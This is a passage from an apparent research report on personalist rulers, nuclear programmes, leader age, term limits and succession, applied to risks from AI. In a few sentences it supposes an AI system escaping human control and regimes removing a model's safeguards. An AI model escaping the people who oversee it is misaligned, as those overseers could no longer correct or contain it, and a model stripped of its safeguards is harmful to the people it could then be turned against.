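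*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (Brown, Fariss and McMahon, 2016) tested a broader version of this idea with worldwide data from 1970 to 2001. Its results support the argument that leaders who have weakened their armies to prevent coups compensate when they face a foreign threat, either by seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or by forming alliances. Iraq again fits this pattern. During the war with Iran in the 1980s, Hussein feared that a larger army would endanger his rule, and his government turned to chemical weapons, the only weapons of mass destruction it had.

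Secret weapons programmes are hard to count, however. Some sources list Peru as a suspected seeker of chemical weapons, but none of the experts whom Brown and colleagues consulted could confirm that it had a programme. The study's results also concern how leaders organize their armies, which is related to personalist rule but distinct from it. The finding about alliances suggests that a ruler with a weak army might rely on a foreign protector, and perhaps on that protector's AI, instead of developing his own AI.

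Personalist rulers may also care less about the consequences of seeking the bomb. In an interview with the university alumni magazine On Wisconsin, Weeks says that a country seeking the bomb often suffers serious international consequences, but that bosses and strongmen do not feel them in the way other leaders do. North Korea, for example, kept funding its programme while many of its people starved. However, Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in 2010 that sanctions destabilize personalist dictators more than other autocrats. Way and Weeks suggest that other autocrats may provoke sanctions only when they have strong support at home, which would make them look less vulnerable to sanctions than they are. If Way and Weeks are wrong, personalist rulers take a greater political risk than others by seeking the bomb.

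A ruler may see pursuing nuclear weapons as the safer choice. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost both power and their lives, which gives other authoritarian leaders a personal reason to want the bomb. For a ruler who expects a foreign invasion, giving up the bomb could be the riskier choice. High rates of pursuit are therefore ambiguous evidence about risk appetite. Similarly, a ruler might rush to acquire AI because he fears a rival armed with it, even if he also fears losing control of his own systems.

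### Wanting the bomb and getting it

Hymans (2012) reports in *Achieving nuclear ambitions* that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitely failed, even though nuclear equipment and knowledge have spread around the world. Building the bomb has become technically easier, but managing the project remains very difficult. Hymans attributes the failures mainly to weak state institutions, which let leaders damage the work of their own scientists. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen*, these leaders tend to motivate scientists through greed and fear, which makes the scientists lose their sense of professionalism.

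In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that the rulers of Iraq and Libya watched their nuclear programmes too little because they had weakened the institutions that could have done it for them. She draws on documents and on interviews with scientists and former officials, among others.

Muammar Gaddafi had tried to create a "stateless state", and some of Libya's nuclear staff stayed at home because of the commute or took second jobs to supplement their pay. Laboratories stood empty while the programme was supposed to be expanding. In Iraq, the heads of the weapons programme hid major failures and delays from Saddam Hussein. He knew they were not telling him everything, but he had nobody capable of checking. Neither ruler had a realistic idea of how long it would take to build a bomb.

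Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that weak institutions ruin complicated projects, but their accounts imply different advice for a ruler. Hymans's account suggests that a ruler should leave the scientists alone. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, however, Iraqi scientists already had enough freedom to keep using their preferred technologies after these had failed. A ruler probably needs both capable managers and an independent way to check their work.

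Personalist rule does not always prevent a state from running a weapons programme well. Way and Weeks use Stalin's Soviet Union to show that one man can dominate a state that still has a highly developed bureaucracy. A 2013 Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book describes Mao's China as the book's main success story. Mao gave the bomb high priority, and the programme's manager, Nie Rongzhen, was free to draw on his scientists' patriotism and professionalism. China tested a bomb after about five years. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they failed.

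Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, describe a "personalist paradox" in which personalist rulers are more likely to want nuclear weapons because little restrains them at home, but less likely to get them because their bureaucracies are weak. They do not find this reassuring, since North Korea succeeded and Syria's Bashar al-Assad nearly managed to hide an above-ground reactor in 2007. Iraq may also have failed only because of bad timing. Braut-Hegghammer judges that it was dangerously close to a major breakthrough when the end of the 1991 Gulf War stopped the programme. Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait at a particularly sensitive moment for the project, so his own recklessness may have kept him from getting the bomb.

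Narang and Sagan also state that only personalist dictatorships have tried to build the bomb after signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they are right, an AI treaty would need especially strong inspections in such countries. But the claim depends on how researchers classify Iran, which signed the treaty in 1968. Way and Weeks date its pursuit of the bomb from 1985 and do not classify it as personalist, though they note that many scholars would for the years under Ayatollah Khomeini.

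### Stopping short of a bomb

A country can also acquire nuclear latency, the technical ability to build a bomb fairly quickly. The usual sign is a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, even on a laboratory scale. Latency is more like AI than a finished warhead is, because the technology also has civilian uses and outsiders cannot easily tell what a government intends.

In data for 1945 to 2000, an otherwise average country had about a 10 percent chance of having a uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing plant in a given year under personalist rule, and about a 5 percent chance under other regimes. Countries with such plants were about 40 percent more likely than others to start a militarized dispute with a given country in a given year, though the chance was tiny in both cases (about 2 in 10,000). The increase was larger where the leader had more personal control, and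 it was statistically significant only for leaders who scored above about two-thirds on the personalism scale.

One explanation is that latency makes an already aggressive ruler bolder, because he expects enemies to hesitate before attacking a country that could soon have a bomb. But a ruler planning a confrontation may build enrichment plants in advance, so some of the aggression may precede the latency. Ordinary military AI could similarly embolden aggressive rulers long before anyone built a system capable of causing a global catastrophe.

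### Whether incompetence would contain a personalist AI programme

If personalist rulers want dangerous technology but usually fail to build it, their incompetence might protect everyone else. Blattman and colleagues found slower economic growth under personalist rule, which also suggests that such governments manage complicated things badly. A ruler who ran an AI laboratory the way Gaddafi ran his nuclear programme would be unlikely to produce a leading model.

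But the ruler might not have to build his own AI model. A company can sell access to its model, a spy can steal it, and a developer can publish its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can then run it. Nuclear suppliers mostly sold equipment and knowledge that buyers still had to turn into a bomb, and many failed at that stage, whereas a copied AI model works as soon as somebody installs it. The ruler would still need data centres and people who could adapt the model to his army or police, and foreign governments could restrict his supply of chips, but using an existing model is much easier than inventing the technology.

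Copying could also let a regime use a system it doesn't understand. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that because personalist leaders prefer loyalists, the people who understand the dangers of new technology may be missing from the regime or have no influence. She adds that overconfidence thrives when nobody knows how a technology will perform. She infers this from general psychology and doesn't test it on rulers, but Hussein's nuclear programme gives it some support, since his staff successfully hid their failures. Staff who hid an AI system's failures would also be hiding its dangers.

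An example with invented numbers shows how much copying could matter. In this example, a competent government has an 80 percent chance of building a dangerous AI system and, if it does, a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster with it, for a total risk of 4 percent. A badly run personalist government has only a 20 percent chance of building the system but a 15 percent chance of then causing a disaster, for a total of 3 percent. If each government instead has a 90 percent chance of obtaining a foreign model, the totals become 4.5 and 13.5 percent, and the personalist government goes from slightly less dangerous to three times as dangerous.

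Even so, a government that copies models will usually be behind the countries that develop them. If a new kind of AI system could escape human control, frontier developers would probably encounter the problem first. An incompetent dictatorship is more likely to cause harm by removing a model's safeguards or by using it for weapons, repression or cyberattacks. These uses could kill many people, and could be catastrophic if the copied model was already dangerous and its developer had contained it only through careful supervision.

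China's AI companies already develop advanced models, so the failed nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya are a poor guide to what China can build. Mao's nuclear programme is a closer precedent, because capable managers had freedom to work under an unchecked ruler. Hymans's argument suggests that progress would slow if Xi replaced the managers of AI companies with loyalists, though the resulting systems would not necessarily be safer.

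## Statistics on time in office: punishment, term limits, age and succession

The models of gambling rulers depend on how leaders lose office, what happens to them afterwards and how long they expect to stay. These prospects differ even between leaders of the same kind of regime. The main source of data on them is the Archigos dataset. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a version that covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and the University of Rochester offers a later version that runs to the end of 2015.

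Archigos identifies the person who actually held power, whether or not they had the title. For example, it treats Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, although he was not formally president. It records whether each leader left under the country's own rules, irregularly (usually through a coup, revolt or assassination), through a foreign invasion or because of ill health. It also records whether the leader went into exile, was imprisoned or was killed within a year of leaving. The one-year limit is meant to exclude punishment for things a leader did after leaving office.

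### What happens to leaders after they leave

In data on 2,130 leaders from 1919 to 2003, Goemans found that about 8 percent of those who left office regularly suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those who left irregularly. Of all the leaders who left irregularly, about 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent died.

The chance of an irregular exit differs by regime type, so the chance of punishment does too. The first column below gives Goemans's estimates for a leader who took office regularly and stayed at peace. The other columns multiply those estimates by the shares above, which assumes that an irregular exit has the same consequences in every regime type.

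| Regime | Irregular removal within five years | Followed by exile | Followed by prison | Followed by death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 5% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Autocracy | 14% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Mixed regime | 23% | 9% | 5% | 4% |

Mixed regimes, which fall between democracy and autocracy, are the most dangerous for their leaders. The autocracy row combines rulers whom a party could retire with rulers who could leave only by dying or by force, so it probably understates the danger for personalist rulers who lose control and overstates it for leaders of well-organized parties.

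Insiders carry out most irregular removals of leaders. In the 501 cases whose causes Goemans and colleagues list, soldiers, other officials or rivals within a military government carried out 334 removals, while popular protest accounted for only 31. This fits Harari's argument that a dictator should worry most about powerful subordinates, though the data cover only human subordinates.

Punishment is less certain than these figures suggest. Only 16 of the 56 autocrats whose countries became democracies between 1974 and 2004 went into exile or prison, and most of the others suffered no personal punishment. It may also be wrong to group exile with prison and death, because many exiled leaders eventually go home and some regain power. If exile is not counted, the share of leaders punished after an irregular removal falls from 80 to about 40 percent.

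### Starting a conflict to avoid a coup

According to the University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza found that insecure leaders start fewer conflicts, which contradicts the idea that leaders in trouble at home look for enemies abroad. In their 2011 book *Leaders and International Conflict*, they explained the finding by separating two kinds of insecurity. Leaders who expect to lose an election have little to gain from a conflict and a comfortable retirement to lose, while leaders who expect a coup have much less to lose and might prevent it through a conflict. They tested this explanation on more than 80 years of conflicts and on the history of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918.

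Goemans estimated the risks of regular and irregular removal separately. The estimates show how a conflict might lower the risk of irregular removal for a mixed-regime leader who came to power irregularly. If he stays at peace, he has about a 33 percent chance of being removed irregularly within five years. If he starts an international crisis in his first year, the chance falls to about 19 percent if he wins and about 21 percent if the crisis ends in a draw. It rises only to about 37 percent if he loses the crisis, but to 62 percent if he starts a war and loses.

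These estimates imply that the leader could start a crisis with up to a 78 percent chance of losing and still reduce his risk of a coup, as long as the crisis never became a war. If losing the crisis meant losing a war, the limit would be about 33 percent. Real leaders would know these odds only vaguely, and the estimated benefit of victory is statistically weak. Leaders also choose when to start a crisis, so those who started one may have been safer to begin with.

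Uganda's Idi Amin is an example of the motive. In 1978 he purged his second in command, and army units loyal to that man revolted. Amin sent troops into Tanzania to pursue the survivors. According to Goemans, contemporaries agreed that his main aim was to deal with the threat from his own army. Tanzania counter-attacked and drove him from power the next year.

Leaders who lose a war also fare worse than if they had not fought it, according to the University of Rochester summary. This weakens the simplest version of gambling for resurrection, because even a ruler who expects a coup can usually make his fate worse and so has some reason to avoid a very bad failure.

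Starting a conflict gave democratic leaders no such protection from irregular removal, and even losing a war did not clearly raise their risk of regular removal. Winning a war did not guarantee reelection either, as Winston Churchill's 1945 election loss shows. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* argues that democratic leaders find it easier to make peace because their hold on office is only weakly linked to war.

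If rulers treat AI similarly, those who fear a coup would accept a high chance of minor failures in return for protection, and would be more careful about failures that could remove them from power. However, a crisis abroad protects a ruler partly by sending potential plotters to the front. An AI research programme does not do this, so the evidence applies better to AI that rulers use to guard themselves or watch their officers.

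### Leaders who cannot run again

Term limits let researchers compare leaders who can seek re-election with those who can't. The usual argument is that the prospect of re-election makes leaders careful, so they should be bolder in a final term.

*Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) uses data on conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001 and a new dataset on term limits. Pairs of democracies were generally less likely to fight than other pairs of states, but this difference disappeared for democracies whose leaders could not run again because of a term limit. In countries with term limits, the pattern of disputes also differed between a leader's last term and the one before it. That comparison is especially useful because the country, its constitution and often the leader stay the same.

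*War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2014) covers 48 democracies with term limits. Leaders in their final term were more likely to start disputes than leaders who could still run again. A recession made disputes more likely only under leaders who could run again. The need for re-election seems to make leaders more cautious in normal times and more willing to enter conflict when the economy is doing badly. A term limit removes both effects, so it should make leaders less cautious in good times and may make little difference in a recession.

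If voters rarely remove a leader for losing a war, as Goemans's results suggest, it isn't obvious why fear of voters should prevent wars. One answer is that elected leaders avoid the wars that voters would punish, so researchers observe only the wars that voters tolerate. Another is that final terms differ in other ways, since a leader in a last term is older and more experienced, and has usually won at least one election as the incumbent.

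In *Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict*, Carter and Nordstrom (2017) consider leaders' own preferences, which matter because a leader who no longer needs votes is free to act on them. A cautious president with a hawkish electorate might become more peaceful in a last term, while a hawkish president with a cautious electorate might become more aggressive. An average across many countries can hide both changes.

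On balance, the two 2014 studies suggest that leaders become somewhat less cautious about military disputes once they can't run again. The result applies to AI only if voters want more caution than the leader does. If voters mainly want jobs and cheap services from AI, a president in a final term could find it easier to slow development. Donald Trump is now in his final term, so his own views on AI should matter more than they would if he faced another election, although Republicans who hope to succeed him still need votes.

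These studies provide almost no evidence about personalist rulers. When China abolished the president's term limit in 2018, Xi gained the prospect of a longer reign without becoming answerable to voters. Olson argues that this prospect gives a ruler more reason to care about the country's future.

### Older leaders

Age could make leaders more or less willing to take risks. Physical aggression usually declines with age, but an older leader has less time left to suffer the consequences of a decision.

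Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) compared leaders' ages with their countries' disputes in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*. In general, older leaders were more likely both to start militarized disputes and to escalate them. The direction depended on the regime:

- In democracies, disputes became more likely as leaders got older.
- In mixed regimes, age also went with more disputes.
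- In the most personalist autocracies the pattern did not hold, and older rulers were, if anything, the calmer ones.

The last result seems to conflict with Valenzuela Correa and Smith's finding that autocrats start more disputes the longer they rule. Both could be true, because rulers of the same age may have held power for very different lengths of time. Suppose that ten more years in office raise the odds of a dispute by 20 percent and ten more years of age lower them by 15 percent. A ruler who stays in power for another decade also ages a decade, so his odds rise by only 2 percent. Researchers can separate the two effects only by comparing rulers who took power at different ages, and there are few personalist rulers to compare.

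It is also hard to know whether age causes the difference in democracies. Voters may prefer an experienced candidate when they expect trouble abroad, in which case the danger would explain the leader's age. A better test would compare countries where an older candidate narrowly beat a younger one with countries where the younger one narrowly won. No comparable test is possible for most dictatorships, since they have no close elections.

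The question is somewhat urgent because the leaders of the most powerful states are old. In December 2026 Xi is 73, Vladimir Putin is 74 and Trump is 80. According to ordinary life tables, a man in his early seventies has about a 60 percent chance of living another ten years. In the earlier example of an AI programme with early gains worth 10, a secure ruler counted the distant loss as 15 and held back. If he is also in his early seventies, he has only a 60 percent chance of living long enough to bear that loss, so he counts it as 9, which is less than the gain of 10, and goes ahead.

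As before, the result could change if he cared about what happened after his rule or expected dangerous AI within two or three years. Good medical care would also raise his odds of survival above those in the life tables.

### The problem of naming an heir

An ageing ruler who names a successor creates a rival. Ambitious officials gather around the heir, who may not want to wait for power. But if the ruler names nobody, his supporters must expect a struggle when he dies, and some may act before it begins. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.

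China's Communist Party has had several such rivals. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mao eliminated Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, and how Deng Xiaoping removed Hu Yaobang and then Zhao Ziyang. Each had been second in the party or its formal head under an older leader. Lin, or his family, attempted a coup. This history makes Xi's failure to name an heir easy to understand.

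European monarchies gradually found a partial solution, primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits the throne. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where primogeniture applied than where nobles elected the king or a brother could inherit. This is partly because a son is usually much younger than the king and can wait for the throne.

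Suppose the throne is worth 100 to an heir, a coup would succeed 60 percent of the time, and a failed coup is worth nothing. A son with an 85 percent chance of outliving the king expects 85 from waiting and 60 from a coup, so he waits. A brother of nearly the king's age, with a 50 percent chance of outliving him, expects 50 from waiting and has a reason to plot. Staying loyal is also less risky for the nobles if they know who will rule next and expect him to let them keep their positions.

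Kokkonen and Sundell's later study, *Leader Succession and Civil War*, examined civil war after monarchs died naturally. Nobody chose the timing of these deaths, so a rise in violence afterwards is good evidence that the succession itself caused it. In 28 states over 800 years, successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, though the risk was much lower under primogeniture.

Few modern dictators can rely on inheritance, but many have written rules for succession. In *Countering Coups*, Frantz and Stein (2017) found fewer coup attempts in dictatorships with formal rules. Such rules make it harder for plotters to coordinate and give ambitious insiders a reason to wait. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) examined constitutions in sub-Saharan Africa and found that rules specifying who takes over made a peaceful change of leader more likely.

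The modern evidence is less convincing than the evidence from natural deaths, because a ruler may adopt succession rules when he already feels safe. The rules also help only if people expect the ruler to follow them. In November 2017 Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's 93-year-old president, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently so that his wife could succeed him. The army intervened within days, and Mnangagwa became president before the end of the month.

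Succession rules affect the risks from AI mainly by changing how much a ruler fears a coup. A ruler needs AI guards less if he has an accepted heir who is content to wait, and his supporters have more to protect because they can expect the regime to last longer. A ruler with no heir has more reason to watch his colleagues and to rush into use any system that might control them.

AI guards could also recreate the crown-prince problem. If they obey only the ruler, nobody can legitimately command them when he dies or falls ill, but anyone else he authorizes to command them gains the means to overthrow him. A rule that transferred control only after several officials confirmed the ruler's death would reduce the danger, but he would have to trust those officials.

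### Do ageing rulers hurry large projects?

A ruler near the end of his life may want to finish something people will remember. If he saw advanced AI as such an achievement, he might refuse to wait for better safety research even if waiting were clearly better for the country.

An invented example shows how strong this motive could be. A rushed AI programme has a 20 percent chance of disaster, and waiting five years would reduce it to 5 percent. The leader values only a success that he lives to see. A 50-year-old has about a 97 percent chance of surviving the delay, so he waits, because his chance of seeing a success is 92 percent if he waits and 80 percent if he rushes. A 73-year-old has about an 82 percent chance of surviving it, so he rushes, because waiting would give him only a 78 percent chance of seeing a success.

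The opposite motive is also plausible. A ruler who thinks he is already assured of being admired after his death may not want to risk his reputation on a machine he doesn't understand. A ruler who cares about being remembered also has an additional reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill everyone, since nobody would be left to remember him.

The evidence that ageing rulers hurry is almost entirely anecdotal. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who led Ivory Coast from independence until his death, built one of the world's largest churches in his home town when he was about 80. Nicolae Ceaușescu cleared a large part of Bucharest in his sixties to build an enormous palace, which was still unfinished when he was executed in 1989. Such examples are weak evidence because people remember extravagant buildings and don't collect stories about old rulers who started nothing.

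Younger and elected leaders have hurried too. A fixed term or a foreign rival can evidently create as much urgency as old age. Juscelino Kubitschek, Brazil's president from 1956 to 1961, was in his fifties and could not serve a second consecutive term. He opened the new capital, Brasília, with less than a year left in office. John F. Kennedy was 43 and competing with the Soviet Union when he asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade.

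The measured effects are on military disputes, and none can be attributed to the wish for a legacy alone. Leaders in a final term may start more disputes because they want a place in history, but no longer facing voters would have the same effect. Older democratic leaders may be in a hurry, or they may have taken office in more dangerous times. Archigos records what happened to leaders but has no data on how they hoped to be remembered.

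There is even less evidence on technology. The 15 or 17 nuclear weapons programmes are far too few to separate the effect of a ruler's age from the effects of his time in power, his type of regime and the threats he faced. A useful test would need data on many large technical projects, including their starting dates and safety records, and on projects that leaders considered and rejected. It is a reasonable guess that an old ruler would rush AI for the sake of his legacy, but no statistics yet support it.

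## Statistics on individual leaders: life history and psychology

Two leaders of the same age who are equally secure in office may accept very different risks. It is hard to test whether such personal differences change what a country does, because leaders seldom change at random. For example, a recession can bring down a government, so if policy shifts under the next leader, the recession may be the cause, not the new leader.

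### Leaders who die in office

Deaths from illness or accident avoid much of this problem, because a heart attack or a plane crash usually has nothing to do with the economy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after. To judge whether the changes were unusually large, they calculated

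J = (1/Z) Σ (POST − PRE)² / (2σ²/T).

PRE and POST are average growth before and after a leader's death, Z is the number of deaths, T is the number of years in each average (five), and σ² is the country's normal year-to-year variance in growth. If it makes no difference who leads, J should be close to 1, since growth goes up and down anyway.

Across all the deaths, the test statistic J was 1.31. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader who is better by one standard deviation adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. When they repeated the test with dates five or six years before each death, they found nothing unusual, as one would expect if the deaths caused the changes in growth.

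The effect came from dictatorships. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders. Among the autocrats, growth changed unusually after the deaths of nine who ruled without political parties, but not after the deaths of 15 who ruled with them. This split is close to the distinction between personalist and institutionalized dictatorship, although some countries without parties were monarchies. Both groups are also very small.

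On average, growth hardly changed after the deaths, because improvements in some countries offset declines in others. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. Unchecked rule seems to widen the range of outcomes. For catastrophic AI risk, that is bad even if most unchecked rulers are careful, because one reckless ruler could do harm that no successor could undo.

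Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after these deaths, but conflict is rare enough that they could have missed an effect. Their 2009 study covered 298 assassination attempts from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. It compared the successful attempts with the failed ones, since luck often decides whether the leader survives. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. Successful assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. These results suggest that individual dictators affect war and institutions as well as growth, though some of the effect may come from the shock of the killing itself.

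### Soldiers and rebels

Leaders' earlier lives are among the few things outsiders can check to identify dangerous leaders before they act. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected data on the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start militarized disputes were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Horowitz and Stam argue that service makes force seem familiar and useful, while combat teaches people the harm it does.

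Leaders who had seen combat were no more likely than others to start disputes, except in extreme autocracies and where civilians had weak control of the military. Horowitz and Stam attribute the exception partly to selection, because aggressive officers are more likely to become leaders in regimes where officers take power by force. In the United States after the Second World War, the general who became president was Dwight Eisenhower, not a more aggressive colleague such as Curtis LeMay or Douglas MacArthur.

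A rebel past also predicts interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015), in *Rebel With A Bomb*, report that former rebels are five times more likely to pursue the bomb than similar leaders with no such past. They argue that people who have fought for control of a state value its independence highly and distrust foreign promises of protection. Such people have also taken a deadly risk and succeeded. The model gives Ukraine about a 9 percent chance of pursuing a bomb in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. With a former rebel as president, the estimate rises to 38 percent.

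Such estimates can make a leader's past seem more informative than it is. An earlier draft, Fuhrmann and Horowitz's *When Leaders Matter* (2013), gives a former rebel a 25 percent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year and other leaders 4 percent. But the calculation assumes a leader who has spent no time in office without a programme, which raises both numbers. In the raw data for the 1980s, former rebels pursued the bomb in 8.4 percent of their years in office and other leaders in 2.2 percent. Even in that decade, a forecaster who expected every former rebel to pursue the bomb each year would have been wrong more than 90 percent of the time.

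The draft lists 41 leaders who pursued nuclear weapons, 29 of them former rebels. Seven of the 29 governed France in the 1950s, when many politicians had been in the wartime resistance, and another seven governed Yugoslavia. Several of them continued a predecessor's programme. However, the association between rebel experience and pursuing nuclear weapons still holds when counting only decisions to start a programme, leaving out the French leaders, or comparing leaders of the same country.

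The link between having been a rebel and pursuing nuclear weapons also holds after adjusting for personalist rule. Having been a rebel multiplies the odds of pursuit by about seven. Personalist rule multiplies them by about three, though the margin of error for that estimate just includes no effect. This fits the suspicion that Way and Weeks's result partly reflects who becomes a dictator.

The argument about independence implies that a former rebel would want AI systems built at home and would distrust an ally's offer to share its own. It does not imply anything about how carefully the ruler would test those systems. Someone who helped overthrow a government might even take the danger of being overthrown by AI more seriously than a career official would.

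### Leaders who studied abroad

Biographical facts such as a Western education can be misleading. In *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024) examined leaders from 1945 to 2000 and found that those who had studied in the West were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But leaders who had studied in a Western country with its own nuclear weapons were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though they were still less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones.

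The explanation is that students absorb what people around them believe. Most Western societies, including the nuclear powers among them, treat chemical and biological weapons as taboo. But students in a nuclear power also see that the bomb brings security and status, and they meet fewer people who consider it shameful. Students don't choose their universities at random, so ambitious families or governments might account for some of the pattern. The pattern also has clear exceptions outside the period studied. Syria's Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London, and his government built a secret reactor and used chemical weapons.

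If the explanation is right, an American degree could leave a future leader either worried about losing control of AI or convinced that no serious country can do without it, depending on the department and when they studied there.

### A score for hawkishness

Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) point out in *The Experiences That Matter I* that many experiences together shape a leader's character, so any single one is a crude measure. Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force*, combine experiences into one score for each of 2,965 leaders. They treat willingness to use force as a hidden quantity and infer it from yes-or-no items, as with the index of personalism in democracies. To fix the direction of the scale, they start by placing Adolf Hitler at the hawkish end and the Dalai Lama at the dovish end.

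The recommended version of the score uses 11 items about military service, rebellion and irregular entry into office, and adds information on political orientation and psychology where it exists. The psychological index covers only 42 leaders, so for nearly all leaders the score summarizes a military and political career. In the model, each item can only raise the score. Combat experience therefore makes a leader look more hawkish, although Horowitz and Stam found that in most regimes combat veterans start no more disputes than other leaders.

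*Leaders and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, tests the score on leaders from 1875 to 2004, adjusting for borders, major-power status and the time since the country last started a conflict. The estimated chance of starting at least one international conflict in a year rises from about 3 percent for the most dovish leader to about 6 percent for the most hawkish.

That comparison uses the two ends of the scale, Bill Clinton and the Greek general Georgios Kondylis, and few elections or successions offer a choice between leaders so far apart. If the relationship has the shape the model assumes, moving from an average leader to one who is one standard deviation more hawkish raises the yearly chance from about 3.6 to 4.3 percent. Some individual scores are also odd. Franklin Roosevelt scores as slightly more dovish than Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister known for appeasing Hitler,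 and Jimmy Carter scores as hawkish.

### Judging personality from a distance

Rulers don't take personality tests, so psychologists study their public statements. In the best-known method, developed by the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, coders count features of a leader's interviews and speeches. For example, if a leader usually describes his own side as the one taking action, the coders infer that he believes he can control events. This trait could matter a great deal for AI, because a leader who overestimates his power over events may dismiss warnings that an AI system could escape his control.

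Scoring leaders' psychology from their words works worst for the rulers it would be most useful to understand. Speechwriters draft formal addresses, translators change the verbs, and a dictator may sound reckless on purpose to frighten a rival. Unscripted interviews are better evidence, but Xi Jinping hardly ever gives them, while Donald Trump talks to reporters almost daily. A difference between their scores could therefore reflect the kind of text available for each.

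Other researchers ask experts or historians to rate leaders. John Harden used such ratings in a 2021 study of American presidents and found that the more narcissistic ones were more likely to unilaterally start disputes with great powers. But historians know which presidents went to war, which may affect how they judge a president's character. A study of one democracy also can't show how narcissism affects leaders' behaviour under personalist rule.

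With language models, researchers can easily score every speech a ruler has given, in any language and by the same rules. But the models could worsen the problem of hindsight that historians face. A model scoring a speech by Saddam Hussein may identify him, and its training data include accounts of the invasion of Kuwait. Removing names and places would help only if the model could then no longer identify the speaker. Scoring living rulers now and comparing the scores with their later decisions would be a fairer test.

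### Whether institutions restrain leaders or select them

Several results suggest that personal traits matter more where fewer people can stop the leader. Economic growth depended on who the leader was in dictatorships without parties, and combat veterans were more aggressive in extreme autocracies. However, *Checks and Balances* found that a leader's hawkishness mattered in machines as well as under bosses.

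Institutions could produce such a pattern by restraining leaders or by choosing similar ones. In Jones and Olken's model, the extra variation in growth caused by replacing a leader is

2θ²(1 − ρ),

where θ is the effect of a leader's quality on growth, measured in standard deviations of quality, and ρ is the correlation between successive leaders. If θ is 2 and ρ is 0.75, the result is 2. It is also 2 if θ is only 1 and successors bear no resemblance to their predecessors. When an American president dies, the vice-president takes over, usually from the same party and with similar policies. The lack of any visible effect in democracies may therefore mean that leaders there have little influence, or that one is much like the next.

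The difference between restraining leaders and selecting them for their risk tolerance becomes important if the restraints disappear. Suppose colleagues would accept a 3 percent chance of disaster for some AI project, and the final decision gives their view a weight of 80 percent and the leader's 20 percent. The accepted risk would be 2.8 percent under a leader who would personally accept 2 percent, and 4.4 percent under one who would accept 10 percent. Another country might have no such restraint but choose only leaders who would accept between 2.8 and 4.4 percent. The two countries would behave alike until an emergency, or an obedient AI workforce, let their leaders act without their colleagues. In the first country, the leader willing to accept 10 percent would then do so, while the second country's leaders would stay between 2.8 and 4.4 percent.

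China may combine institutionalized selection with personalist rule. The party promoted Xi when its senior members still had a say, and has since lost much of its ability to restrain him. If a leader's appetite for risk depends mostly on how he was selected, Xi may still be fairly cautious. There is much less reason to expect caution from a successor who wins a struggle at the top, since he would not have gone through the same selection process.

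### Forecasting an AI decision from a biography

Suppose a forecaster gives a typical leader a 20 percent chance of approving a dangerous AI deployment. If something in a leader's past doubles the odds, the forecast rises to 33 percent. Under strong institutions, the same background might multiply the odds by only 1.2, which gives 23 percent. These multipliers are guesses, because all the ones estimated from data come from decisions about war and weapons.

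Known backgrounds also do little to distinguish today's most important leaders. Neither Xi nor Trump has taken up arms in a rebellion. Xi spent about three years in uniform as secretary to a senior defence official and saw no combat, which puts him in one of Horowitz and Stam's more dispute-prone groups. Trump never served in the military. These facts are weak evidence of how readily either leader would use military AI, and almost no evidence of whether either would believe an engineer who said a system was becoming uncontrollable.

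Biography should be most useful for predicting the choices of a new ruler who faces few restraints and has to decide quickly. Fuhrmann and Horowitz find that former rebels who seek nuclear weapons tend to begin early in their time in office. Once a ruler has been in power for 14 years, as Xi has, his record in office is a better guide than what he did as a young man.

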